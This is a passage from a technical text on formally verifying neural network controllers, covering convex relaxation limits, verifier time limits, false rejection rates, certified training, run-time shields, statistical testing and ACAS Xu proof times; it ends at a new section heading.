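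Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested that hope in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that the existing verifiers of this kind that they knew of fit into one framework, and computed the best result any method in it could achieve. The experiments, on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, used more than 22 years of processor time. For each network, there were some images for which a verifier couldn't prove robustness and an attack couldn't disprove it. Even the best possible result didn't significantly reduce the number of these images. They concluded that there is probably an inherent limit to what this whole class of methods can prove.

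The subtracting network from the explanation of linear relaxation is a small example of the barrier. Its output is always 0, but the relaxation can prove only that it is at most 1. Better lines cannot tighten this bound, because each triangle is already the tightest convex region around its own neuron. The bound is loose because the triangles leave out the fact that the network's two pairs of neurons always agree.

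*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) showed a way past this particular barrier that still handles one neuron at a time. The triangle depends only on the neuron's weighted sum, and one can do better by considering the separate inputs. Take ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle gives

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2

which is 1 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, although the true value there is 0. It is also true that

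ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ x₁ + 1 and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ x₂ + 1

and the bound with x₂ gives exactly 0 at that point. With inequalities of this type, a fast algorithm proved more than the best possible triangle-based method could. The improvement has limits. A neuron with a single input gains nothing from it, so the subtracting network stays unproved. And computing the tightest convex relaxation of an entire network is no easier than verifying the network exactly.

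Branch and bound overcomes the barrier by splitting the problem into smaller ones, but looser bounds require more splits. For a gate with a complete verifier, the barrier therefore mostly lengthens computing time, and the gate refuses the policy if time runs out.

### Time limits

Verification time can vary widely between two controllers with the same architecture, task and starting states. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to drive round an obstacle to a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network with ordinary training, and had to split the problem repeatedly, but took 2.3 seconds for the one trained for robustness. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 640 boxes for the ordinary network and 25 for the robustly trained one. With a one-minute limit, a gate using either tool would have accepted the robustly trained controller and rejected the other, though both are safe.

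Verdicts can also change when only the verification software changes. In 2025 JuliaReach took 40 minutes to prove the less robust double pendulum safe. Its developers then reworked the libraries for Taylor models, and in 2026 it took 14 minutes. A gate with a 30-minute limit would have rejected the controller in 2025 and accepted it in 2026.

A verifier that returns "unknown" quickly may still be limited by computing time. JuliaReach stopped after 9.5 seconds on the quadrotor because its bounds were too loose. It could prove the specification in 10 seconds when its developers reduced each of the six starting ranges to 1 per cent of its width. Covering the full ranges with boxes of that size would take 10¹² such proofs, or more than 300,000 years of computing. CROWN-Reach, which loses less precision per box, proved the specification over the full ranges with 1,024 boxes.

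The verification method can matter more than the time limit. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) compared their method for checking neural barrier functions with two general-purpose solvers, dReal and Z3. On a benchmark with two state variables, dReal checked a barrier with 32 neurons in 1.3 seconds but had no answer for one with 64 neurons after three hours. Their method, which examines the linear pieces along the barrier's boundary, proved the 64-neuron barrier valid in 2 seconds. However, it took nearly four hours on a barrier with three layers of 32 neurons for a spacecraft with six state variables.

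Very long time limits don't always help either. The continuous-control analysis of the taxiing aircraft replaces the network in each cell with a straight-line formula plus an allowance for error, and the result is sound only if the allowance is large enough. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, to check the allowances. For about 80 per cent of the cells, neither could prove or refute that the allowance was large enough. Most of α,β-CROWN's attempts ran out of time even with a 12-hour limit, while nnenum mostly stopped with errors. The researchers suspect that the form of the property caused these failures, because it compares the output with the input and the tools are designed for conditions on the output alone. In the cells that were settled, most allowances were large enough and a few were about 5 per cent too small. Increasing every allowance by 10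 per cent lowered the share of safe cells only from 84 to 83 per cent, but most cells still lack a formal proof that the allowance is large enough.

### Assumptions harsher than reality

A specification usually requires safety against every disturbance in a set, including combinations that never occur in practice. If a policy fails only against those combinations, rejecting it is correct by the definition used here, because the policy doesn't meet its specification. The engineer still can't deploy a policy that would have been safe on the road.

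In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the result can depend on one such assumption, about how the pilot responds to advice. The system tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and for most advisories the pilot may choose among several accelerations. For one of the starting climb rates, all three tools that ran the benchmark proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle value, but CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst value. Verification can't determine whether the second assumption is too harsh, because that depends on how pilots actually behave.

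In lane keeping, a standard analysis makes the harsh assumption that the road's curvature takes its worst value after the car has chosen its steering, although real cars have cameras that can detect the next bend. Suppose that the car's offset y from the middle of the lane changes by u + d at each step, where the steering u is at most 2 in either direction, the effect d of the road is at most 1.5 in either direction, and y must stay between −1 and 1. If the car has to choose u before it measures d, no starting position is safe, because even if it aims for the middle, the road may push it to 1.5. If it measures d first, every starting position in the lane is safe, because y + d is at most 2.5 in either direction and steering can take off 2, which leaves the car within 0.5 of the middle.

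*On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) demonstrates this with a more realistic steering model and a five-step preview. It computes the set of states from which some controller can keep the car in its lane forever, both with and without the preview. From a starting state that is safe only with the preview, a simulated car that used the preview stayed in its lane, while one supervised using the set computed without it left the lane at the second step.

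The same idea reduces false alarms when engineers check neural controllers. They compute a set of states that takes the visible road into account, and a network verifier searches for inputs that would make the network steer the car out of that set. In a lane-keeping case study, including this preview of the road reduced the number of false alarms, and the check still found real faults in all three neural controllers within minutes.

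A proof may also fail because it is tied to one policy. Zhang and colleagues trained a barrier function for a drone flying past a tree trunk. When dReal checked it together with the steering law used in training, known as the nominal policy, it found a counterexample close to the edge of the safe region. At that point the nominal policy makes the barrier function fall at a rate of 1.30, whereas with no steering the function would rise slightly. Their method checks only whether some permitted command keeps the drone inside the region, and it confirmed that the barrier is valid. A run-time filter can then follow the nominal policy and change its commands only where necessary. Rejecting the nominal policy on its own was reasonable, but rejecting it with the filter would have been a mistake.

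### Why the false rejection rate is seldom known

To calculate the false rejection rate, one has to know how many candidates are safe. Nobody knows which of the rejected policies are safe, because they have no proof of safety. Test results don't settle this, since an unsafe policy can pass its tests. The second network in the highway study did so, and its failed proof was not a false rejection.

An engineer can still find limits for the rate by working further on the refused policies. Suppose that the gate accepts a candidates. For the refused ones, a slower and stronger verifier proves that p are safe, a falsifier finds real failures in q, and r remain undecided. If the proofs are sound, at least p of the refused policies are safe and at most p + r are, so

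p/(a + p) ≤ false rejection rate ≤ (p + r)/(a + p + r)

In the invented batch of 1,000 candidates, the gate accepted 300. Before any further work, all 700 refusals are undecided, and the false rejection rate could be anything from 0 to 70 per cent. If the stronger verifier then proves 350 of them safe and the falsifier finds counterexamples for another 80, the rate must lie between 54 and 67 per cent. (The true rate was just under 67 per cent.) More proofs raise the lower limit, and more counterexamples reduce the upper one. The verifier can spend days on each policy because nobody is waiting to use the policy, and a random sample of the refusals is enough to estimate the rate.

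The upper limit depends on how well the falsifier finds failures. Random simulation rarely reaches the states where a controller struggles, so it helps to start runs where recovery is only just possible. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) does this for cruise control and lane keeping by computing a set of states from which some controller could stay safe, then testing the candidate from states on the boundary of that set. These starting states exposed failures in a controller's first reactions. Failures that build up under a lasting disturbance, such as a long bend, tended to appear only when the method also generated difficult disturbances. The controllers in the study were deliberately simple and badly tuned, so it's unclear how many failures the same search would find in a well-trained network.

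CORA is the only tool in the competition with a result for all 23 problems. It proved 13 safe over their full starting ranges and found violations in 7. Of the remaining three, other tools proved the double pendulum safe, while docking and full-range CartPole are undecided. CORA's false rejection rate is therefore between 1 in 14 and 3 in 16, or 7 to 19 per cent. JuliaReach attempted 13 of the 14 problems known to be safe and failed to prove two, so its rate is at least 15 per cent.

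An unattended gate in regular use would probably do worse, because it would have to check controllers its developers had never seen, using settings chosen in advance. CORA's developers adjusted its settings by hand for each benchmark, and they had already worked on the same 12 benchmarks the year before. Several of the 23 problems also share networks, so they are not independent tests.

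## Ways to reduce false rejection

When a safe controller fails the proof, an engineer can run a sharper analysis, which takes more computing time. The engineer can also train a replacement that is easier to prove safe, though it often performs worse, or redesign the system so that the proof no longer depends on that controller, though the redesigned system sometimes overrides its best controller.

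### Sharper analysis

Branch and bound tightens loose bounds by halving the box of starting states and analysing each half separately. The verifier halves any box it can't prove safe again, so the number of boxes can double each round, reaching 2ᵏ after k rounds. Halving the range of every state variable once takes one round per variable, which can mean 4,096 boxes for a drone with twelve uncertain variables.

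The work grows more slowly if the verifier settles some boxes before splitting the rest. If it settles a share s of the open boxes in each round and splits the others in two, the number of open boxes changes by a factor of 2(1 − s) per round. At s = 0.6 the factor is 0.8, and the open boxes soon run out. At s = 0.4 it is 1.2, and after 20 rounds there are about 38 open boxes for each original one. A small improvement in the bounds can therefore determine whether the proof finishes.

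Splitting at neurons can double the work in the same way, so it pays to split only the neurons that matter. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout the box is already linear and needs no split. For the others, the straight line above the ReLU is furthest from it at z = 0, where the error is

−u · l/(u − l)

This error is 1 for a neuron with inputs between −2 and 2, but only about 0.1 for one with inputs between −0.1 and 3. A verifier can multiply each neuron's error by its influence on the final bound and split the neuron with the largest product.

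Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons of uncertain sign. These extra neurons make verification harder, and the benchmark's designers tripled the time limits for the rewritten networks. A gate could thus accept one controller and reject another that behaves identically.

Backward analysis saves work by discarding states that cannot lead to a failure. Akinwande and colleagues start with the whole operating domain and compute a box of states that might reach the unsafe set in one step. They then repeat the calculation on that box, because bounds are tighter on a smaller domain.

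In the earlier loop, where the next state is x + u and the policy is u = −x/2, suppose the domain runs from −10 to 10 and states of 2 or more are unsafe. A verifier that treats x and u as unrelated calculates that u is at most 5, so only states of at least 2 − 5 = −3 can reach the unsafe set in one step. Between −3 and 10, u is at most 1.5, which raises this lower bound to 0.5. The next two rounds raise it to 2.25 and 3.125, and further rounds bring it closer to the true value, 4. If the system starts between −1 and 1, the first two rounds cannot prove that the next step is safe, but the third can.

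On a six-variable aircraft attitude-control benchmark, this narrowing reduced the volume of the computed set by a factor of about 200 but took 4 to 15 times as much computing time. Akinwande and colleagues then combined the two directions, analysing most steps forwards from the starting states and the last few backwards from the unsafe ones. The combination proved safety 4.5 to 7 times as fast as forward analysis alone for a unicycle model and 1.7 times as fast for the aircraft. It took about three times as long on an easy benchmark, the cart on a spring. For the largest unicycle controller, it cut the time from 49 minutes to 7, so a gate with a ten-minute limit would have accepted that controller only with the combined method.

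### Training networks to be provable

If engineers can retrain the network, they can try to train one that even simple bounds are enough to verify. This approach is called certified training, and most of the evidence on it comes from image classifiers. The property to be proved there is that the classifier still labels an image correctly when each colour value changes by up to ε, for example by 2 steps on a scale of 255.

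Ordinary training reduces a loss L, which measures the network's errors on the training images. Interval training also uses interval bound propagation to compute L_ver, an upper limit on the loss that any permitted change to the image can cause. It reduces a mixture of the two:

κ · L + (1 − κ) · L_ver

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A newer method called MTL-IBP replaces L with the loss on the worst image that an automated attack can find. This is a lower limit on the worst possible loss, so the method works on the true worst case from both sides.

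The network that computes the absolute value of x twice and subtracts the results always outputs 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −2 to 2. Training that penalises this range can shrink the weights of the redundant neurons to zero. The function stays the same, and interval arithmetic then proves the property immediately. Set-based training applies the same idea with more flexible sets, such as zonotopes. Robust training can also speed up closed-loop proofs, as the two navigation controllers in the 2026 competition showed.

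Ladner and colleagues give results for six classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. These are the source of the 60,000 properties from which Kaulen picked his competition problems. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no permitted change to the image alters the correct label. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

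| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 of 10,000 | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 of 10,000 | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 of 10,000 | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 of 10,000 | 3.7% |
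| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 of 10,000 | 7.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 of 10,000 | 12.4% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out.

The gap between the two accuracies overstates the false rejection rate, because it includes images for which some permitted change does produce a wrong label, and refusing them is correct. For the first network, the gap is 17.5 percentage points, of which these images account for 10.9 and timeouts for 6.6. The property is true for 66.04 per cent of images if it fails in every timeout, and for 72.62 per cent if it holds in all of them. The false rejection rate is therefore at most 6.58/72.62, or 9.1 per cent. At 8/255 the gap is wider, at 21.7 points, but the false rejection rate is at most 3.6 per cent.

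The two networks at 2/255 also show that the network that is easier to verify is not necessarily the more robust one. The wide network has lower certified accuracy, but if the property holds in every case where the verifier timed out, its true robust accuracy is 74.6 per cent, which is more than the narrow network can reach.

Certified training lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that these networks generally do far worse on such images than ordinarily trained ones. Training for protection against larger changes lowers accuracy further, and the narrow network's standard accuracy is 26 points lower at 8/255 than at 2/255.

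Part of the accuracy loss in earlier publications came from poor tuning. Every method can trade one of the two accuracies for the other, but researchers usually reported only one setting. Kaulen and colleagues searched the settings systematically and, for most methods, found some that beat the published results on both accuracies. They also found that recent methods had improved less on older ones than their inventors claimed, especially for large changes. These methods also take longer to train. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for them, reports that MTL-IBP takes (M + 2) times as long as ordinary training, where M is the number of steps in the attack.

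### Training controllers together with certificates

A controller's proof concerns the whole closed loop, so its training has to take the physics into account. To obtain a controller π together with a Lyapunov function V, an engineer can train both networks to reduce

Σ max(0, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) + m)

The sum runs over sampled states x away from the resting point, and m is a small margin. A state adds to the sum only if V fails to fall there by at least m. Because both networks appear in the formula, training can repair a failure by changing either the certificate or the controller. A controller trained alone might be safe but have no certificate simple enough to find.

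A verifier then checks the condition over the whole region. If it finds a counterexample, the engineer adds that state to the training data and trains again. This loop is called counterexample-guided synthesis. Li and colleagues present it alongside certified training, which reduces the verifier's bounds over whole boxes of states.

The 2026 network competition included a drone controller that the α,β-CROWN team had trained jointly with its Lyapunov function, using certified training. PyRAT failed on this benchmark, which showed that a controller that suits one verifier may still fail with another. A training loop also checks many candidates with the same verifier, so if the verifier has a soundness bug, an unsafe controller has more chances to pass.

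An "unknown" result can also guide training. In *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Wang uses a verifier that divides the state space by branch and bound. The method draws new training states from any part where the verifier can't establish the barrier conditions, even if it has found no counterexample there. Wang tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional navigation task, and reports a larger safe region than with earlier neural barrier functions.

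In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach on more tasks. They kept the policy fixed and trained only the certificate, a network that, like a barrier function, marks out a safe region the policy never leaves. Their benchmark, Cersyve-9, has nine tasks, including lane keeping, balancing a pole and guiding a robot dog past an obstacle, each with two to six state variables. The robot dog task uses a neural policy, and the other eight use simple linear controllers.

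Training runs in three stages. The first trains the certificate on sampled states to approximate the region. The second uses a fast search to find counterexamples in batches and trains the certificate on them. When the search finds almost no new ones, an exact solver either proves the certificate or returns another counterexample. The first stage also penalises differences in which neurons are active at neighbouring states, so that the network has fewer linear pieces and the solver's task is easier.

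Yang and colleagues obtained proved certificates for all nine tasks. The network competition's version of this benchmark, cersyve, includes two certificates per task, one from before the counterexample training and one from after it, for a total of 18. The 2026 results cover only 12 instances, of which α,β-CROWN proved six and found violations in the other six. This is what one would expect if the instances were six before-and-after pairs and the training had repaired every certificate, but the totals don't show which ones failed.

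The main drawback of training on counterexamples is that it tends to shrink the region, because leaving states out is an easy way to make a certificate valid. In some of the experiments the region disappeared altogether, and an empty region is always valid but useless. Yang and colleagues counteract this by looking for states just outside the region that meet the safety constraint and from which the policy enters the region in one step. These states can safely be added, so training penalises the certificate for leaving them out. A gate will still refuse the policy if the proved region doesn't contain all the starting states in the specification.

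Computing time and the accuracy of the dynamics model also limit these results. Verifying a fairly small certificate for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. For tasks with nonlinear physics, Yang and colleagues replaced the equations with a neural network trained to imitate them, because their solver needs piecewise-linear functions. Those proofs apply to the learned dynamics, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge differ from real robot dynamics.

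### Proving a smaller part of the system

A large policy does not need its own proof if a proved fallback controller can always take over. In the Simplex architecture, a switch monitors the system's state and hands control to the fallback before the large policy can cause a failure. A shield is a run-time filter that replaces only the actions that fail a check.

A proved certificate provides both the check and the fallback. In Yang and colleagues' design, the system starts inside the certificate's region. At each step, the shield computes the state that the large policy's action would lead to. It allows the action if that state is in the region and otherwise substitutes the fallback's action, which the proof guarantees will keep the system inside. The system therefore stays in the region whatever the large policy proposes.

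For the simplified cruise controller, the earlier barrier function gives the region d ≥ w²/(2B), and the fallback brakes at B = 5 m/s². Suppose the car is closing in at 10 m/s and the large policy asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s² until the next decision, 0.1 seconds later. The closing speed would rise to 10.2 m/s, which requires a gap of 10.4 metres, and the gap would shrink by 1.01 metres in the meantime. The shield allows the command only if the current gap is at least 11.41 metres. At 11.2 metres, it would reject this command but let the car coast.

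The proof covers the fallback, the check and their effect in the physics model. It doesn't cover whether the large policy drives smoothly or reaches its destination. The proof holds only if the car starts inside the region. If the lead car can brake, the check must also account for every next state that braking could produce.

With a shield, the gate no longer has to reject a large policy just because it is hard to verify. But the shield can wrongly reject individual actions, since the proved region usually leaves out some states from which the fallback would also be safe. A looser analysis or a shrunken certificate makes this region smaller, so the shield wrongly rejects actions more often.

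An unproven shield is a poor substitute for formal proof. Nath and colleagues tested a neural barrier function trained to meet the safety conditions only on sampled states. It overrode a controller whenever an action looked unsafe, but only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

In one method, a large planner, such as a diffusion model or a vision-language model, proposes a path, and a small neural network issues the commands that keep the robot close to it. Most of these tracking controllers have two hidden layers of eight neurons. The verifier does not analyse the planner. It takes a fixed path and proves that the robot avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal within 100 steps, from every state in a small starting box and under every disturbance up to a set size.

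The proofs took about 100 seconds for a wheeled robot, 2 minutes on average for a drone moving in a vertical plane, and 36 minutes for a drone with twelve state variables. Proving a path in flight would take too long, so Nath and colleagues prove a library of paths in advance. When the planner proposes a new path, the robot follows the most similar one in the library. If the obstacles have moved, a program can check the stored reachable sets against the new layout in 0.12 seconds.

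The price is that the robot follows a path near the planner's proposal instead of the proposal itself. Nath and colleagues calculate how large the library must be to keep the difference small, for systems without disturbances. Let p be the probability that a random path from the planner is close enough to the proposal, and assume that the controller can provably track all such paths. The probability that none of C random paths is close enough is

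(1 − p)ᶜ ≤ e^(−pC)

To keep this below 5 per cent with p = 0.05, the library has to draw on 60 paths.

False rejection matters less here because a refused path requires only another attempt. If 16 per cent of a planner's paths are safe and the verifier fails to prove half of those, the engineer needs about 12 or 13 attempts per accepted path. The tracking controller still has to be easy to verify. In one experiment, larger tracking networks followed the path more closely and the true reachable set shrank, but the computed set grew, so a gate could refuse the better controller.

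The better the large policy, the less often a fallback has to intervene. Nath and colleagues also had the tracking controller follow paths directly from the planner, without the library. It stayed safe on 94.4 per cent of 126 paths from a diffusion model, 81.5 per cent of 108 from a flow-matching model, and 16 per cent of 50 from a vision-language model. Even a perfect filter would therefore have replaced about 6, 19 and 84 per cent of these paths, respectively.

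The highway study gives a similar lower limit on how often shields intervene. In the runs with weak brakes and an emergency stop ahead, the network almost always crashed without a proved filter and never crashed with one, so each filter must have overridden the network in nearly every run. Filters would probably intervene much less often in ordinary traffic.

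## The cost of proof against the cost of simulation

More precise analysis, retraining and shields all add to the work a proof requires, while a simulated run of a small controller takes a fraction of a second. Whether a proof is worth the work depends mostly on how rare a failure the engineer needs to rule out.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose a policy breaks its specification in a share p of situations, and an engineer simulates n situations chosen independently at random. All n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). To keep this probability at or below α for every policy that fails at rate p or more, it is enough to have

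n ≥ ln(1/α)/p

runs without a failure. For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, which explains the 3/n used earlier for planted failures. If each run takes 0.1 seconds on one processor core, the costs are:

| Failure rate to support | Clean runs needed | Time on one core | Time on 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3.5 days | 5 minutes |
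| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 9.5 years | 3.5 days |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9999 per cent multiplies the number of simulation runs by less than 5, whereas lowering the bound on the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion multiplies it by a million.

A test of this kind can also reject a policy that is good enough. If the engineer tolerates one failure in 1,000 runs, a policy that fails once in 10,000 has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 runs for the same confidence, and the engineer has to choose it in advance because adding runs after a failure invalidates the calculation.

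The formula covers a single candidate. If a team tests K unacceptable policies and each has probability α of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as Kα. Dividing α by K for each test corrects this, and the requirement becomes

n ≥ ln(K/α)/p

for each candidate. With 1,000 candidates and a tolerated failure rate of one in 1,000, each needs about 9,900 runs instead of 3,000. The number per candidate grows slowly with K, but the whole batch now takes 9.9 million runs.

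### Rare-event sampling

In most of those billions of runs, nothing interesting happens. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If a situation x has probability P(x) on the road and Q(x) in the simulation, a failure in x counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ P(x)/Q(x), summed over the failing runs

Suppose that the lead car makes an emergency stop on one trip in a million, and that the policy crashes on 1 per cent of those trips. The crash rate from this cause is then one in 100 million, and ordinary simulation would need about 10 billion runs to produce 100 crashes. If the simulated lead car makes an emergency stop in half of all runs, 20,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each crash is given a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million, so the estimated crash rate is still one in 100 million.

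The method saves this much only if the engineer knows where the failures are. The other 10,000 runs contain no emergency stop. If none of them crashes, they show only that ordinary trips crash less often than about 3 times in 10,000. A policy that crashed on one ordinary trip in 100,000 would probably complete all 10,000 runs without a crash, and the estimate would then be too low by a factor of about 1,000.

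Splitting requires less prior knowledge. The engineer defines milestones on the way to failure, such as ever smaller margins above the required gap. Whenever a run reaches a milestone, the simulator copies it and continues each copy with different random disturbances. The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares of runs that get from one milestone to the next. If one run in ten reaches the next milestone at each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion, and 1,000 runs per stage make 9,000 in all. The typical error of this estimate is about 30 per cent at best. Splitting works well when the system approaches failure gradually. It works badly with a network that issues a disastrous command in one tiny region of its inputs, because a run can go from a comfortable margin to a crash without passing any useful milestone.

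A temporal-logic specification can supply the margin. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for regulators to score policies whose internals they can't inspect. Each run gets a number for each rule, positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it, and the size of the number shows by how much. For the cruise controller, the number would be the smallest value of D − 1.4v − 10 over the 5 seconds. The kind of proof described so far needs the network's weights, so simulation may be the only option for a regulator without them.

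In one of Sakano and colleagues' two case studies, a policy drove 100 runs in the video game Mario Kart. Even if all 100 had obeyed a rule, they would support only the claim that the violation rate is at most 3 per cent. Sakano and colleagues explicitly leave rare events and coverage to other methods. They also used their scores to guide retraining, after which the share of runs that obeyed a rule rose by 43.8 per cent on average across six rules in the two studies, but the worst violation became milder for only three.

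### Statistical verification

Statistical verification applies the sample-size formula to a formal specification. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) built it into the training of two neural controllers, one for a pole balanced on a cart and one for a drone with twelve state variables.

They begin with an ellipsoid of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably stable under a linear model of the physics. They train a network on a sample of scenarios from this region, then test it on new random ones. If it fails any, they add those scenarios to the training set, resume training, and restart the test from scratch. Restarting matters because a network trained on its failures will tend to pass those scenarios. Once the network passes, they enlarge the ellipsoid along one axis and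 repeat until no axis can grow further.

They aimed for a failure rate of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, which takes about 460 clean runs by the formula above. But every enlargement and every retry is another attempt, so the number of runs needed also depends on K. Keeping the overall confidence at 99 per cent across 100 attempts would take about 920 clean runs per attempt.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the drone. If these factors compare volumes, both ellipsoids became about 57 per cent longer per axis on average, because the cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve. The proof excludes every failure in its linear model, whereas the statistical check used for the larger regions allows a failure in up to 1 per cent of scenarios.

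A 1 per cent check still catches many bad policies. For each system, Curcio and colleagues also tested four policies they had trained with standard reinforcement learning. In the original region, these broke the constraints in 2.6 to 13.7 per cent of scenarios for the cart and 5.3 to 47.6 per cent for the drone. Finding policies that passed required much more computing than 460 runs. On 1,000 cores, the basic version of the method took 2.5 hours for the cart and 14.3 hours for the drone.

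### What more runs cannot fix

The same experiments produced failures that more runs in the original simulator would not have revealed, because that simulator was wrong. The policies from the first stage of training had passed the statistical check for the original region. In later trials, one of the two cart policies failed to stabilise the pole, and neither drone policy completed its course in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer.

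If a simulated run and the corresponding real run have different outcomes with probability at most δ, then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + δ

More runs can lower only the first term. If δ is one in 1,000, even a billion simulated runs without a failure support only the claim that the real failure rate is at most about one in 1,000.

Proofs depend on their models in the same way. Curcio and colleagues flew the real drone with a powerful fan blowing at it. Their final policies completed the course, but the mathematically certified linear controller failed, mainly because the real dynamics differed from its model.

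The choice of starting states also limits what a simulation test can show. Curcio and colleagues sampled them uniformly from the region, but a real drone will start in some parts more often than in others. If it starts in any part up to M times as often as the test does, its failure rate can be up to M times the rate under uniform sampling. Suppose a policy always fails in a corner that makes up 0.5 per cent of the region. A test of 460 uniform samples misses this corner about 10 per cent of the time. If a tenth of real flights start there, M is 20 and the policy fails on a tenth of its flights. A proof avoids this problem because it covers the corner however often the drone starts there.

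### Computing time and the ACAS Xu networks

The best record of how long proofs take is for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on when to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 networks that together use less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs.

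Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, that many runs would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 2 in a million. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and others, therefore used a specialised SMT solver to prove properties of the networks. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in 3.5 hours, or about 5 minutes each. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving this for 41 networks took 110 hours in total, and attempts on four more timed out. The longest successful proof about a single network took 50 hours.

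The size of the input region had a strong effect. For one network, the researchers took a fixed input and proved that the advice stays the same when each input changes by up to δ:

| δ | Time to prove |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds |

Making the five-dimensional box ten times as wide made the proof about 2,400 times as long, which is less than the 100,000-fold increase in the box's volume.

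Larger networks are harder to verify because each ReLU can double the number of cases, which *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies as a major obstacle for SMT solvers. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoided nearly all of them by splitting a ReLU into cases only when necessary. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others. The 41 long proofs needed about 37,000 splits each, so the exponential worst case was a poor estimate of the work required for these networks.

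Algorithms then improved quickly. *NNV* (2020) reports that Reluplex took a total of 11,880 seconds to check the property about an aircraft directly ahead. NNV's exact method was 25 times as fast, taking about 8 minutes, and its approximate method was 625 times as fast, taking about 19 seconds. The approximate method gains part of its speed by allowing "unknown" as an answer, which leads to false rejections.

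Exact analysis can still be slow when a tool computes more than it needs to. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports that computing exact reachable sets for individual ACAS Xu networks took from 2 to 18 hours, with some runs unfinished after 48. The output set of one network consisted of almost 680,000 pieces. Over-approximating the same sets took between 16 minutes and an hour. A verifier that only has to decide whether one property holds can skip most of this work.

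Ladner and colleagues report that the 186 ACAS Xu problems in the network competition originally took from seconds to days to run, and that some runs never finished. In 2026 each attempt at a problem had a limit of 116 seconds, which was chosen to fit the whole set into six hours and is not a measured proof time.

The ACAS Xu proofs concern a single network decision. Verifying a closed loop over time takes longer, as Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) found in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* for controllers that choose each command by gradient descent. Such a controller starts from a default plan and improves it over several rounds before it acts. The verifier has to analyse every round as well as the physics, so the effective horizon is the number of control steps multiplied by the number of rounds per step. For a cart with a pole, 50 control steps with 8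 rounds each make 400 rounds. The formula for a single gradient has more than 31,000 terms in its numerator alone.

The analysis took 5.4 hours on one core and covered a range of cart positions a tenth of a millimetre wide, with every other starting value fixed. If each such slice took as long, covering 10 centimetres would take about 226 days. Dividing a second variable into 1,000 slices would raise this to about 620 years. In 5.4 hours, one core could have simulated almost 200,000 runs at 0.1 seconds each. If none failed, the runs would support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 65,000 over whatever range of starting states the engineer chose. Le and colleagues simulated only 50 runs, to illustrate the reachable sets. Their controllers are not neural networks, but the computation needed to verify neural controllers grows in the same way with horizon and state dimension.

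### The human work

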